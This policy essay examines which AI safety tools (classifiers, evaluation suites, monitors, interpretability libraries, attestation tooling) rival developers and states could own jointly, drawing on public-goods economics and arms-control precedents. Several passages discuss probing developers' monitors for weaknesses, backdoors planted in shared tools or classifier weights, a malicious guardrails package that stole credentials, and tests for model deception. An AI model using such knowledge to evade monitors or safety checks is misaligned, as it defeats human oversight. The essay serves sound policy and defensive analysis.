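# Which AI safety infrastructure should be jointly owned public goods

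## Five kinds of safety tool, who controls them, and what joint ownership means

AI safety infrastructure consists of tools and services outside an AI model that help people test the model, monitor its behavior, understand how it arrives at its answers, or verify claims about it. Most of it falls into five kinds: classifiers, evaluation suites, monitoring tools, interpretability libraries and attestation tooling. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), build many of these tools for their own use. Government institutes, universities and small nonprofits build others and often give them away.

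Much of this work overlaps. Two developers testing whether their models can help with a cyberattack need much the same software, as does a government checking both. Rivals could therefore own some tools together. Some safety tools are close to public goods (one party's use leaves no less for others, and keeping anyone out is hard), which gives each rival a reason to wait for another to pay. But a rival or an attacker may learn something from a shared tool, and a flaw in it affects all its users at once. The balance of benefits and risks differs between tools, and often between parts of the same tool.

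*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety infrastructure as hardware, software or organisational systems and processes "external to an AI system" that facilitate AI safety research and development. This definition is a little narrow for the question of ownership, because it excludes tools that rivals could own together but that don't facilitate research, such as a classifier that blocks requests in a live product. The paper also treats verification mechanisms, which include attestation, as a separate field from infrastructure.

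### The five tools

A **classifier** is a model that reads what users send to an AI system, or what the system writes back, and labels it as allowed or harmful. Engineers traditionally train one on thousands of hand-labelled examples, from which it infers the rules. A newer kind takes a written policy along with the text and returns a label with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models of this kind. OpenAI tested them with ROOST, a nonprofit for open safety tools, and released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It also offers traditional classifiers through its Moderation API, which it hosts, and keeps a third tool, Safety Reasoner, in house. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute.

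An **evaluation suite** is a set of test tasks together with a harness, the software that runs the tasks on a model and records the scores and a log of every attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, controls Inspect, a widely used harness. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests for Inspect. In Petri, which Anthropic launched in 2025, one model simulates situations that might lead the tested model to deceive or to cooperate with harmful requests, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in the spring of 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

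**Monitoring tools** either watch a model while it works or analyze the record afterwards. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open tool of the second kind, written at UK AISI and Meridian Labs. It turns the transcript of a finished run into a report on a single timeline, with each label linked to the passage that supports it. The demonstration covers a run of about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person could read closely. The nonprofit Transluce makes a comparable tool, Docent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built its own, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Developers mostly control the live monitors for their own models, although UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 exercise in which the institute probed frontier companies'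 internal monitors for weaknesses. Incident databases are also monitoring tools. The existing public ones, such as the AI Incident Database, depend on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and so miss whatever companies don't disclose.

An **interpretability library** is software for reading and altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a question to an answer. The researcher supplies the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), a prompt and an instruction about where to look. The library returns the activations or, if the researcher has changed them, the model's resulting answer. Bucknall and colleagues cite NNsight, which an academic team centred on Northeastern University maintains, as their example of a research code package. Control over the library matters less than control over the weights. Anyone can run NNsight on a model with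 downloadable weights, but only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer admits, can do this kind of work on it.

**Attestation tooling** produces a signed statement about what hardware, software or model is running, which an outsider can check. The statement is typically based on a cryptographic fingerprint of the software. The outsider checks the signature against a root of trust, a key or component that everyone has to trust for any such statement to be meaningful. For hardware, the chip's manufacturer usually holds that key. Elsewhere, control is more spread out. C2PA, a common specification, binds information about the origin of an image or recording to the file. SPIFFE/SPIRE lets software services and AI agents prove their identity to one another, and HPE contributes to it, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Tools that could attest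 to how much computing power went into a training run are much less mature, and Bucknall and colleagues called their development nascent in 2025.

### Code, content and records

Each of these tools has three separable parts: the code (the software itself), the content someone loads into it (test questions, weights, rules), and the records it produces. A small example from UK AISI's *Inspect* shows all three. The content is a short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, a question about where Hannah will look for it, and the correct answer, "pantry". The code sends the question to the model, has it criticise its own reply, and passes the result to another model for marking. The record is the log of the exchange, with its score.

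| Tool | Code | Content | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The program that feeds in text and acts on the label | The policy and the model's weights | Labels, with the reasoning behind them |
| Evaluation suite | The harness | Test questions and expected answers | Scores and logs |
| Monitoring tool | The program that scans transcripts | Definitions of the behaviours to look for | Reports and stored judgements |
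| Interpretability library | The program that reads and alters activations | The weights of the model under study | Saved activations |
| Attestation tooling | The programs that sign and check statements | Keys and a list of approved fingerprints | Signed statements |

Different organizations can supply the parts of a tool at different times. OpenAI released its open classifier in October 2025. Five months later, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added a set of policies written as prompts for that classifier. Anyone who prefers other rules can replace the policy without changing the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to Petri's library, and a government could write more, keep them secret, and still run the same program.

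Records are useful even when the code is open. Pilditch and colleagues note that outside evaluators can re-examine the stored results of an analysis without running the judging models again, and that a new run may give different labels. Someone who has the code but not the records can therefore repeat the procedure and still be unable to check the original finding.

Weights count as content because an engineer loads them into a program, but the fit is awkward because they determine nearly all of a classifier's behavior. "Open" also means less for weights than for code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. The recipient of an open-weight classifier can train it further but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what data it was trained on.

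### What joint ownership means

Joint ownership is an arrangement in which several rivals share the right to change a tool, the right to decide who may use it, and the duty to pay for it. "Share" has a strict sense here: no owner can exercise these rights alone, and none can lose its say except under rules it accepted beforehand. The shares need not be equal, and an owner may pay in staff or computing time instead of money. Six things need allotting in any arrangement for a common tool:

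- the right to use it;
- the right to alter it, meaning to make and run a changed copy of one's own;
- the right to decide on changes to the version that everybody else relies on;
- the right to exclude others from using it;
- the right to withdraw, on known terms about what the leaver keeps;
- the duty to pay for its upkeep.

People often confuse joint ownership with open licences, common standards and shared services. In their simplest forms, the four arrangements divide these rights as follows.

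| | Open licence | Common standard | Shared service | Joint ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Anyone | Anyone who implements the specification | Customers the operator accepts | The owners and those they admit |
| Alter | Anyone, in their own copy | Each party, within its own implementation | The operator | The owners, on agreed terms |
| Decide on changes | The original owner or its steward | The standards body | The operator | The owners together, by a voting rule |
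| Exclude | Nobody, for versions already released | Nobody, if the text is public; the body may refuse a certificate | The operator | The owners together |
| Withdraw | Users keep their copies; the owner may stop work | A party may stop conforming and lose compatibility | Users may leave, without the tool | An owner may leave on terms set beforehand |
| Pay | The original owner or donors | Each party, for its own implementation | The operator, or users through fees | The owners, in agreed shares |

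Rivals that adopt a common standard share only a text. Bucknall and colleagues cite international cryptography standards, under which countries developed common security frameworks but kept their own secure implementations. Rivals who vote in the standards body may jointly own the text, but each solely owns the product it builds.

Joint ownership is compatible with openness. Joint owners can decide together to publish their code under an open licence, giving up the power to exclude anyone from that version. They still share control of the next version and its costs.

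Ownership also depends on whom the steward answers to, where the steward is the body that maintains a shared tool and decides on changes to it. If a foundation holds the copyright on behalf of rivals who elect its board and can replace it, the rivals are joint owners in every way that matters. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that the tool would be independent of any AI lab and its results would look neutral. The announcement doesn't mention OpenAI or Google getting a vote or having to help pay for the tool. Petri therefore changed stewards without becoming jointly owned, though a new steward may well have been what it needed.

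### Two test cases

The British government owns Inspect, but anyone may use it. UK AISI, a directorate of the science ministry, published it under the MIT licence, as Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) reported. That licence lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the software. More than 240 people have contributed to it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, and the testing organisation Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect. Several governments' institutes used it in a joint testing exercise, alongside the Singaporean platform Moonshot, but Bucknall and colleagues add that neither platform was the result of international cooperation.

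If a Chinese institute wanted Inspect to log something that UK AISI would rather leave out, it could propose the change. If UK AISI refused, the institute could make its own version but couldn't change the one everybody else runs, so Inspect is open but has only one owner.

The freedom to copy gives users less control over a test harness than over ordinary software. If the steward of ordinary software ignores its users, they can move to a rival copy. But much of a test harness's benefit comes from everyone running the same one. Once two institutes' versions diverge, they can no longer assume that their scores are comparable, so the institute that leaves loses some of that benefit too.

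The companion library, Inspect Evals, has an open licence, so organisations can use it without paying for it or controlling it. Arcadia Impact, which ran the project at the time, named UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation RAND among the library's users in the same appeal in which it asked for $50,000 in bridge funding. By November 2026, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) said that the project would accept code only from contributors approved in advance, while everyone else could report problems and send in logs.

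For the opposite case, imagine a database of attacks on AI models that only paying member companies may search. It is a club good, because many companies can use it at once but its operator can exclude non-members. The members own it jointly only if they control it, and paying for exclusive access does not give them control. If an operator sets the fee, chooses the members and designs the database, the members are subscribers to a shared service. If the members elect the board that makes these decisions, and can dismiss the operator, they own the database jointly, even though the public cannot see it. Three founding companies might also hold all the votes while twenty others only subscribe, in which case the founders are joint owners and the rest are customers.

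Such a database also shows why withdrawal needs a separate rule. A company that leaves can stop paying, but it and the other members will still know about the attacks they read in each other's reports. The agreement has to specify whether the departing company's entries stay in the database.

### Who the rivals are

Among companies, the rivals are the frontier developers, which compete for customers and staff and have lately begun to cooperate. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to open their own standards body, without government oversight, around the turn of the year. None of the three is among the more than one hundred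 inaugural partners that NVIDIA lists for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that shares open security tools and includes Microsoft and Amazon.

Among states, the main rivals are the United States and China. Other states matter because they own tools that both might use (Britain and Singapore each have a harness) or because they could host a common body. Scientists from the two rivals already work together. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab alongside Western colleagues, all in their individual capacities. Cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited. The examples Bucknall and colleagues give are a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

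Companies and states have different reasons for sharing a tool, and different worries about it. A company may join a shared project to save money, or to stay in a market by keeping its products compatible with those of others. Bucknall and colleagues write that states cooperate with rivals to manage dangers that no state can manage alone, to reduce the risk of unintended escalation, or to split a cost too large for one. Developers worry about their trade secrets, while states worry that a joint project will expose their own infrastructure or that the other side will plant a backdoor in the common code.

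Joint ownership is also harder to enforce between rival states than between companies. Companies under one legal system can write their voting rules and payments into a contract and sue over a breach. No court can compel the United States or China to pay its share or to stop using a tool after leaving, so an arrangement between them has to rely on what each can check for itself. This makes arrangements with fewer commitments attractive. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. It wanted to make Soviet weapons safer, which didn't require joint ownership. Rival states have taken on heavier commitments when the cost of a project required it, as with the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER, though ITER is nine years behind schedule.

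The two levels overlap, since American rules on exports and foreign investment already limit what an American company may share or jointly own with a Chinese one. Three developers in California can decide among themselves who votes on a shared classifier, but if a developer in Beijing asks to join, the US government has a say.

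## Whether safety tools are public goods and why markets may undersupply them

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it. To illustrate rivalry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number can enjoy. Land is excludable, but a streetlight is not, because whoever pays for it can't stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

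| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | Private good: food, computing time | Common-pool resource: fish stocks, the time of an open project's maintainers |
| Non-rivalrous | Club good: a cinema, a members-only database of attacks | Public good: national defence, published code |

Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954. He considered only rivalry, and divided all goods into private ones and ones that everybody consumes in common. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. Critics objected that most of what governments provide, such as roads and hospitals, fits neither of Samuelson's types, because the service gets worse as more people use it. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson agreed and replied that he had described two poles, with most real cases lying between them. In 1965 James Buchanan covered some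 of these intermediate cases with a theory of clubs, in which a group shares a good such as a swimming pool and keeps everyone else out. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that users of common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, often write and enforce workable rules for themselves.

A safety tool can fall into several cells of this grid at once. Its code is non-rivalrous, because a copy costs almost nothing. Its owner can make the code excludable by keeping it on a private server, or non-excludable by publishing it. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) argues that excludability depends on technology and institutions, not on the good itself. Radio broadcasts, for example, were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people. Publishing a safety tool makes it a public good, so nobody can decide whether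 to publish it by first asking whether it is one.

Other parts of a tool are limited. Running a classifier takes computing time, which is a private good and can be expensive, as OpenAI's safety reasoning shows. Anyone can send a bug report to an open library, but each report takes maintainers' time away from the others. Reading a test question doesn't use it up, but once it leaks into training data, it becomes less informative for everyone.

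Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish a world with safe AI systems from the tools that help bring it about. No one can exclude a country from the benefit of avoiding a global catastrophe, but the tools "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". AI safety could therefore be a public good even if every tool for achieving it were private, so a case for sharing the tools needs evidence about the tools themselves.

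### How much to supply, and who pays

A loaf of bread goes to one buyer, so it is worth baking if that buyer values it at more than it costs. Everyone can use the same unit of a public good, so the benefits add up. Samuelson's condition for the right amount is that the group should keep adding to the good until

*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

where each *MB* is what one user gains from a further unit and *MC* is what that unit costs.

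Suppose a testing tool costs 10 to build and five developers would each gain 4 from it. The total gain of 20 is twice the cost, but a developer that builds the tool alone loses 6. If all five share the cost equally, each pays 2 and has a net gain of 2. But each would do better if the other four paid 2.5 apiece, because it would then gain 4 without paying. If all five wait for the others to pay, nobody builds the tool.

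With so few developers, that outcome isn't certain. Three of them could pay 3.33 each and still come out slightly ahead, whereas two would have to pay 5 each and would lose. Once exactly three have agreed to pay, each has a reason to stay, because the project would fail if any of them dropped out. Getting three to agree is difficult, because every developer would rather be one of the two that don't pay. The textbook prediction of free riding is therefore more reliable for a group of thousands than for the handful of companies at the frontier.

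If one of the five has far more users to protect and gains 12 from the tool, it builds the tool alone for a net gain of 2, and the other four can use it free. Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, which might set safety standards for their own purposes and benefit everyone else. The idea may also explain why companies already release safety tools. A developer that needs a classifier for its own products has done most of the work of building it by the time it decides whether to publish.

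A privileged group can still end up with too little of a public good. Suppose tests are added to the tool in batches, each costing 10 and worth half as much as the previous batch.

| Batch | Gain to the large developer | Gain to each of the other four | Total gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

The group should build two batches, since the second is worth 14 to the five together. The large developer stops after one because the second is worth only 6 to it. The tool is then free and useful but half the size it should be, and anyone who only counted open safety tools would miss the shortfall.

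Samuelson's condition is also hard to apply because it requires knowing how much everyone truly values the good. He saw that people have a reason to hide this. For example, a developer that expects to pay in proportion to its gain will understate that gain. A club can partly get around this by excluding anyone who claims to get nothing from the tool. According to *Retrospectives*, Buchanan devised clubs partly so that individuals could each pay their own price for a shared good.

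### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

In these examples, one finished tool serves everybody. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good can depend on the sum of contributions, on only the largest (best-shot), or on only the smallest (weakest-link). Compared with the ordinary sum case, he found that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Nobody gains by leaving the work to others under the weakest-link rule, because no one else's effort can replace theirs. Under the best-shot rule, one good effort makes all the others redundant, so everyone can hope that somebody else will make it.

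Varian applies the three rules to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Where total effort counts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free ride. This can be the wrong party, because the one that values reliability most may not be able to provide it at the lowest cost. Where the weakest link counts, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since nobody has a reason to exceed it. If the parties are identical, that level can also be the best one for the group. If they differ, adding more parties tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs of effort. Best-shot goods do no worse than total-effort goods in Varian's model, unlike in Hirshleifer's, so whether the best-shot rule causes extra undersupply depends on the details of the model.

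Experiments provide some support for the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn under each rule. The results strongly confirmed the theory's predictions, with the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. They also note that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. This is some reason to doubt that developers would free ride as much as that theory implies, although laboratory participants, unlike developers, don't risk losing customers to one another.

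Safety tools, or parts of them, fall under all three rules.

| What counts | Examples | Why supply falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Best contribution | An evaluation harness, an interpretability library | Each party waits for another to build a good one |
| Sum of contributions | Test questions, incident records | Each party adds less than the group would want |
| Weakest contribution | Classifiers and monitors running at every developer | The party that gains least from the effort sets the level |

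Blomquist and colleagues classify larger goods in the same way. They treat breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as best-shot goods, common assessment standards as summation goods, and basic monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link good.

Writing a safety tool and running it can pose different public-good problems. Writing a classifier is a best-shot problem, because the best one anyone writes could serve all five developers. Running it is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker blocked by four developers will try the fifth. Joint ownership can help with building a tool, but giving a developer a vote on the code doesn't make it run the tool. A developer that won't run it needs money, technical help or a legal obligation.

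### The argument for shared provision

The argument for joint ownership starts from the claim that safety tools benefit parties that didn't pay for them. Suppliers can't capture those benefits, the argument goes, so they produce too little, and rivals should own the tools jointly to make up the difference. Each step is open to objections, and the step from undersupply to joint ownership is the weakest.

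**Benefits spill over.** *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the broadest version of this claim. In its model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. Companies then profit from deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, and other people bear much of the resulting risk. Anything that makes checking cheaper, such as an evaluation suite, therefore helps many people who never paid for it.

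One objection is that the supplier may not want some of these spillovers. Blomquist and colleagues observe that better interpretability could both improve oversight and help someone build riskier applications, so a company or government that publishes its work may strengthen a rival. In their view, harmful-content monitors and testing protocols can be kept clearly separate from capabilities work, but evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning can't. The spillover argument is therefore stronger for a simple testing harness than for a tool that relies on an advanced model to do the testing.

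**Suppliers can't capture the benefits.** Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this step in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A valid benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has some value *V* to society, and its producer captures a fraction α of that value, between 0 and 1. Society should keep investing until the last unit of spending adds only as much to *V* as it costs. The producer counts only α times that addition, so it stops sooner. In the example of five equal developers, each captures 4 of the total gain of 20, so α is 0.2. A lone builder would need an α of more than 0.5 to gain more than the cost of 10.

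The conclusion holds whenever α is below 1, but the size of the shortfall depends on how far below. If producers capture nine tenths of the value, the shortfall may be small. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 and leave its actual value to future research.

Suppliers may also profit from a tool in ways that make it worse. A company that controls a benchmark can choose tasks on which its own models do well, and Esposito and Zhang show that the temptation to do so grows as more depends on the scores. They conclude that the market produces too many flattering tests and too few independent ones. If they are right, more money alone won't solve the problem, because it also matters who chooses the tasks.

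Catalini and colleagues write that the market systematically underprovides verification tools, but they derive this from theory and don't measure how many tools there are or how many there should be. Their advice to companies complicates the claim, because they urge firms to build private collections of failure logs and near misses, arguing that the ability to verify AI's work will be a competitive advantage. They also warn governments that, left to private incentives, this data becomes "a proprietary moat rather than a shared utility". Both statements can be true if companies produce valuable records but don't share them, which leaves other firms to repeat mistakes that someone has already found. Catalini and colleagues add that a library of rare failures has the features of a natural monopoly, meaning that one large collection serves users better than several small ones.

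Besides undersupplying or hoarding safety tools, developers may duplicate them. If each of the five developers gained 12 from the testing tool, each would still gain by building its own for 10. If they all did so and kept the results private, they would spend 50 in total instead of 10. Esposito and Zhang see this duplication in companies paying separately for human review and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own system) without adding to a common stock of tests.

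Their data are good evidence for a narrower point, that the experts who can write hard test questions are scarce and expensive. The data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, and cover more than a thousand people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. These people earned on average 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This doesn't show that companies hire too few of these experts, since a well-functioning market would also pay more for a scarce skill.

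The strongest reason to doubt that safety tools are undersupplied is that developers and governments already give many away. But those who release a tool may not pay for its upkeep. The usual example is OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet used and few companies funded. Free tools may also be worse than their users would together be willing to pay for. I think some shortfall is likely for upkeep and for hard test questions, where costs recur, but I am less sure about code that a developer would write for itself anyway.

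Even a proven shortfall would not establish that joint ownership is the remedy. *Which Goods Should Be Public* treats the choice between political and market supply as a matter for a theory of institutions, to which the theory of public goods can contribute. In the five-developer example, at least three arrangements could supply the tool without common ownership. A government could pay slightly more than 6 of the cost, after which any one developer would gain by building the tool. It could instead buy the tool outright and publish it. The developers could also hire whichever of them can build it most cheaply, which would deal with Varian's problem of the wrong party doing the work.

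The law can change incentives too. Varian shows that when safety depends on everyone's total effort, the right amount of effort results from fining the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses. For weakest-link problems, he recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if its care fell below a set standard. Catalini and colleagues also favour liability and insurance, along with public money for shared datasets, harnesses and audit formats.

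Esposito and Zhang want publicly funded institutes that are legally insulated from the companies they test. A test suite owned jointly by five developers would fail that requirement, because all five would like a test that their models can pass. Each would object to questions that favoured a rival, but their rivalry would not prevent a test that is too easy for all of them.

Joint ownership doesn't eliminate free riding either. Someone has to set up and fund the arrangement, and each developer would still prefer that the others did. The owners can exclude developers who don't pay, which turns the tool into a club good. But then the developer with the weakest safeguards may not get the tool, and an attacker needs only one such developer. If the owners publish the tool instead, they can no longer make anyone pay.

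A duty to share could even reduce supply. The developer in the earlier example gains 12 from a tool costing 10, so it would build the tool for itself and come out 2 ahead. If it had to share the tool, and free use by rivals cost it 3 in lost business, it would lose 1 overall and wouldn't build it. Blomquist and colleagues raise this worry about private investment, and add that treating safety as everyone's responsibility may weaken the accountability of the few companies and states best placed to act. They argue by analogy with fields such as climate, nuclear safety and public health, and offer no new data. They don't recommend a policy, but they warn against spending time on an international agreement for something that a single organisation can do well alone.

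The case for joint ownership is stronger when a party needs a say over the tool as well as a copy of it. More British funding for Inspect, for example, wouldn't give a Chinese institute any say over what Inspect logs, and the institute may decline to rely on the results even if the software is good. The other remedies are also weaker between states, because no authority can tax the United States and China to fund a common tool or fine them for neglecting it, but this weakens joint ownership too.

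## What a shared tool gives to attackers and to rival states

Sharing a safety tool gives other people a copy of it, a say over it, or both, and they may use either against whoever shared it. An attacker can study a copy to look for ways around the tool, and a rival who has a say over the tool can change it for everyone.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state runs when it cooperates with a rival on AI safety.

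Safety work may make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both safer and more capable. A state might object to this because it wants to be the only one to benefit, or because it thinks nobody should have the capability yet.

The work may also help the rival, which worries a state that is ahead or believes it is. Sharing evaluations carries this risk because the elicitation techniques testers use to find the upper limit of what a model can do also improve its ordinary performance. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that phrase in their standing instructions. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a score to aim for.

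Cooperation may expose sensitive information that has little to do with AI. Estimating how much damage a model could do to a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see how the operator guards the building.

Finally, a partner could use its access to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets anyone who knows about it get around the tool. A backdoor in a verification tool would let a state appear to keep an agreement while breaking it.

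Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of cooperation against these risks.

| Area | More capability everywhere | More capability for a rival | Sensitive information exposed | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
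| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification tools and protocols appear easier to share because the parties can mostly rely on what they all already know. A verification tool checks a claim, and the parties can agree beforehand which claims it will check. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, records existing practice.

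These areas don't match the five kinds of tool exactly. Attestation tooling belongs under verification, but an evaluation suite is split between infrastructure (its harness) and evaluations (its test questions). Infrastructure also includes jointly run computing clusters, which a partner could misuse far more easily than a harness.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore make an exception for general evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot. They think these frameworks probably don't expose sensitive information, and that cooperating on evaluation infrastructure probably wouldn't improve a rival's capabilities the way sharing evaluation methods might. This makes sense, because a framework contains no knowledge of pathogens or power grids until someone loads test questions into it. But the exception doesn't cover tampering, since a partner could plant a backdoor in a framework as in any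 other program.

The ratings are judgements, and none is worse than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations, and they didn't try to compare the benefits of the four areas. A single rating can also fail to separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. Verification is rated no worse than evaluations on opportunities for harm, yet a backdoor that conceals a treaty violation could do much more damage than one that distorts a test score.

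Arms control offers two precedents for limiting what a rival learns. The United States described Permissive Action Links, which guard against unauthorised detonation, to the Soviet Union. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory with agreed sensors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the maximum resolution as 30 centimetres, slightly coarser than commercial satellite images. A joint commission must certify any new sensor, and the sensor must be on sale to all members.

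The two main rivals left the treaty despite these limits. The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russia's restrictions on flights over parts of its territory, and Russia then began to withdraw too. According to *Treaty on Open Skies*, a summary by the American nonprofit NTI, Russia complained in its withdrawal bill that the United States could still get the treaty's data from its NATO allies. A state that left a jointly owned safety tool might also keep receiving its records through allies that stayed.

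Official contact can also stop while a joint project still exists. About ten years ago, China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Rival states that jointly own a safety tool would need rules for maintaining it while official contact is suspended.

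### Backdoors from outsiders

An attacker can tamper with a shared tool without co-owning it. The open-source program guardrails-ai checks the inputs and outputs of language models. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of it on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the incident's severity at 9.6 out of 10. The malicious version stole credentials and tried to spread to every other package it could reach, according to another OSV entry, *MAL-2026-3607* (2026).

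Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had leaked through their own systems, but they told anyone who had installed the version to treat the machine as potentially compromised. A company that installed the tool during those two hours to make its AI safer could have had its passwords stolen.

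The malicious code spread through public distribution, but public scrutiny helped to catch it quickly. Subtler flaws can last much longer, even in a published standard, as the suspected backdoor in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG did. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. This is good advice for code, which outsiders can read, but it helps less with a classifier's weights, because a backdoor spread across billions of numbers leaves no suspicious line for a reviewer to find.

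### Which tools have a key

Cryptographers have long distrusted secrecy as a way to stop attackers from studying a tool. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must depend only on its keys and everything else should count as public knowledge.

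The principle is based on how hard different secrets are to keep and replace. Many people have to know a design, and changing it after a leak takes a long time. A key is short, few people need it, and its owner can generate a new one in seconds. Petitcolas concludes that security systems in general should have as few secrets as possible and that those secrets should be easy to replace.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the design will leak, but they need not publish it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates false confidence and keeps away outsiders who might find flaws. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, is more favourable to secrecy, since an attacker who doesn't know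 the design has to probe the system and may set off an alarm.

A safety tool is easiest to share if its users can publish everything except a small secret, like a key, that they can replace.

| Tool | Closest thing to a key | How easily its users can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation tooling | The signing key | Easily in software, with difficulty in chips already sold |
| Evaluation suite | Held-out items, the test questions kept secret so that no model can be trained on them | Slowly, because experts must write new ones |
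| Monitoring tool | The random choice of which transcripts a person will read | Immediately, by drawing again |
| Interpretability library | None, and it needs none because it doesn't block anyone | Not applicable |
| Classifier | None | Only by retraining, which may leave some of the same weaknesses |

Held-out items let a steward publish the harness while keeping the test valid, but a developer that runs the test on its own computers can see the questions, so each such run risks a leak. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure environments that keep the test data private during an evaluation.

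A classifier is the hardest case, because the weights that make it work are also what an attacker wants. Its owner can keep the weights secret, but under Kerckhoffs's principle, security shouldn't depend on a secret that is large and slow to replace.

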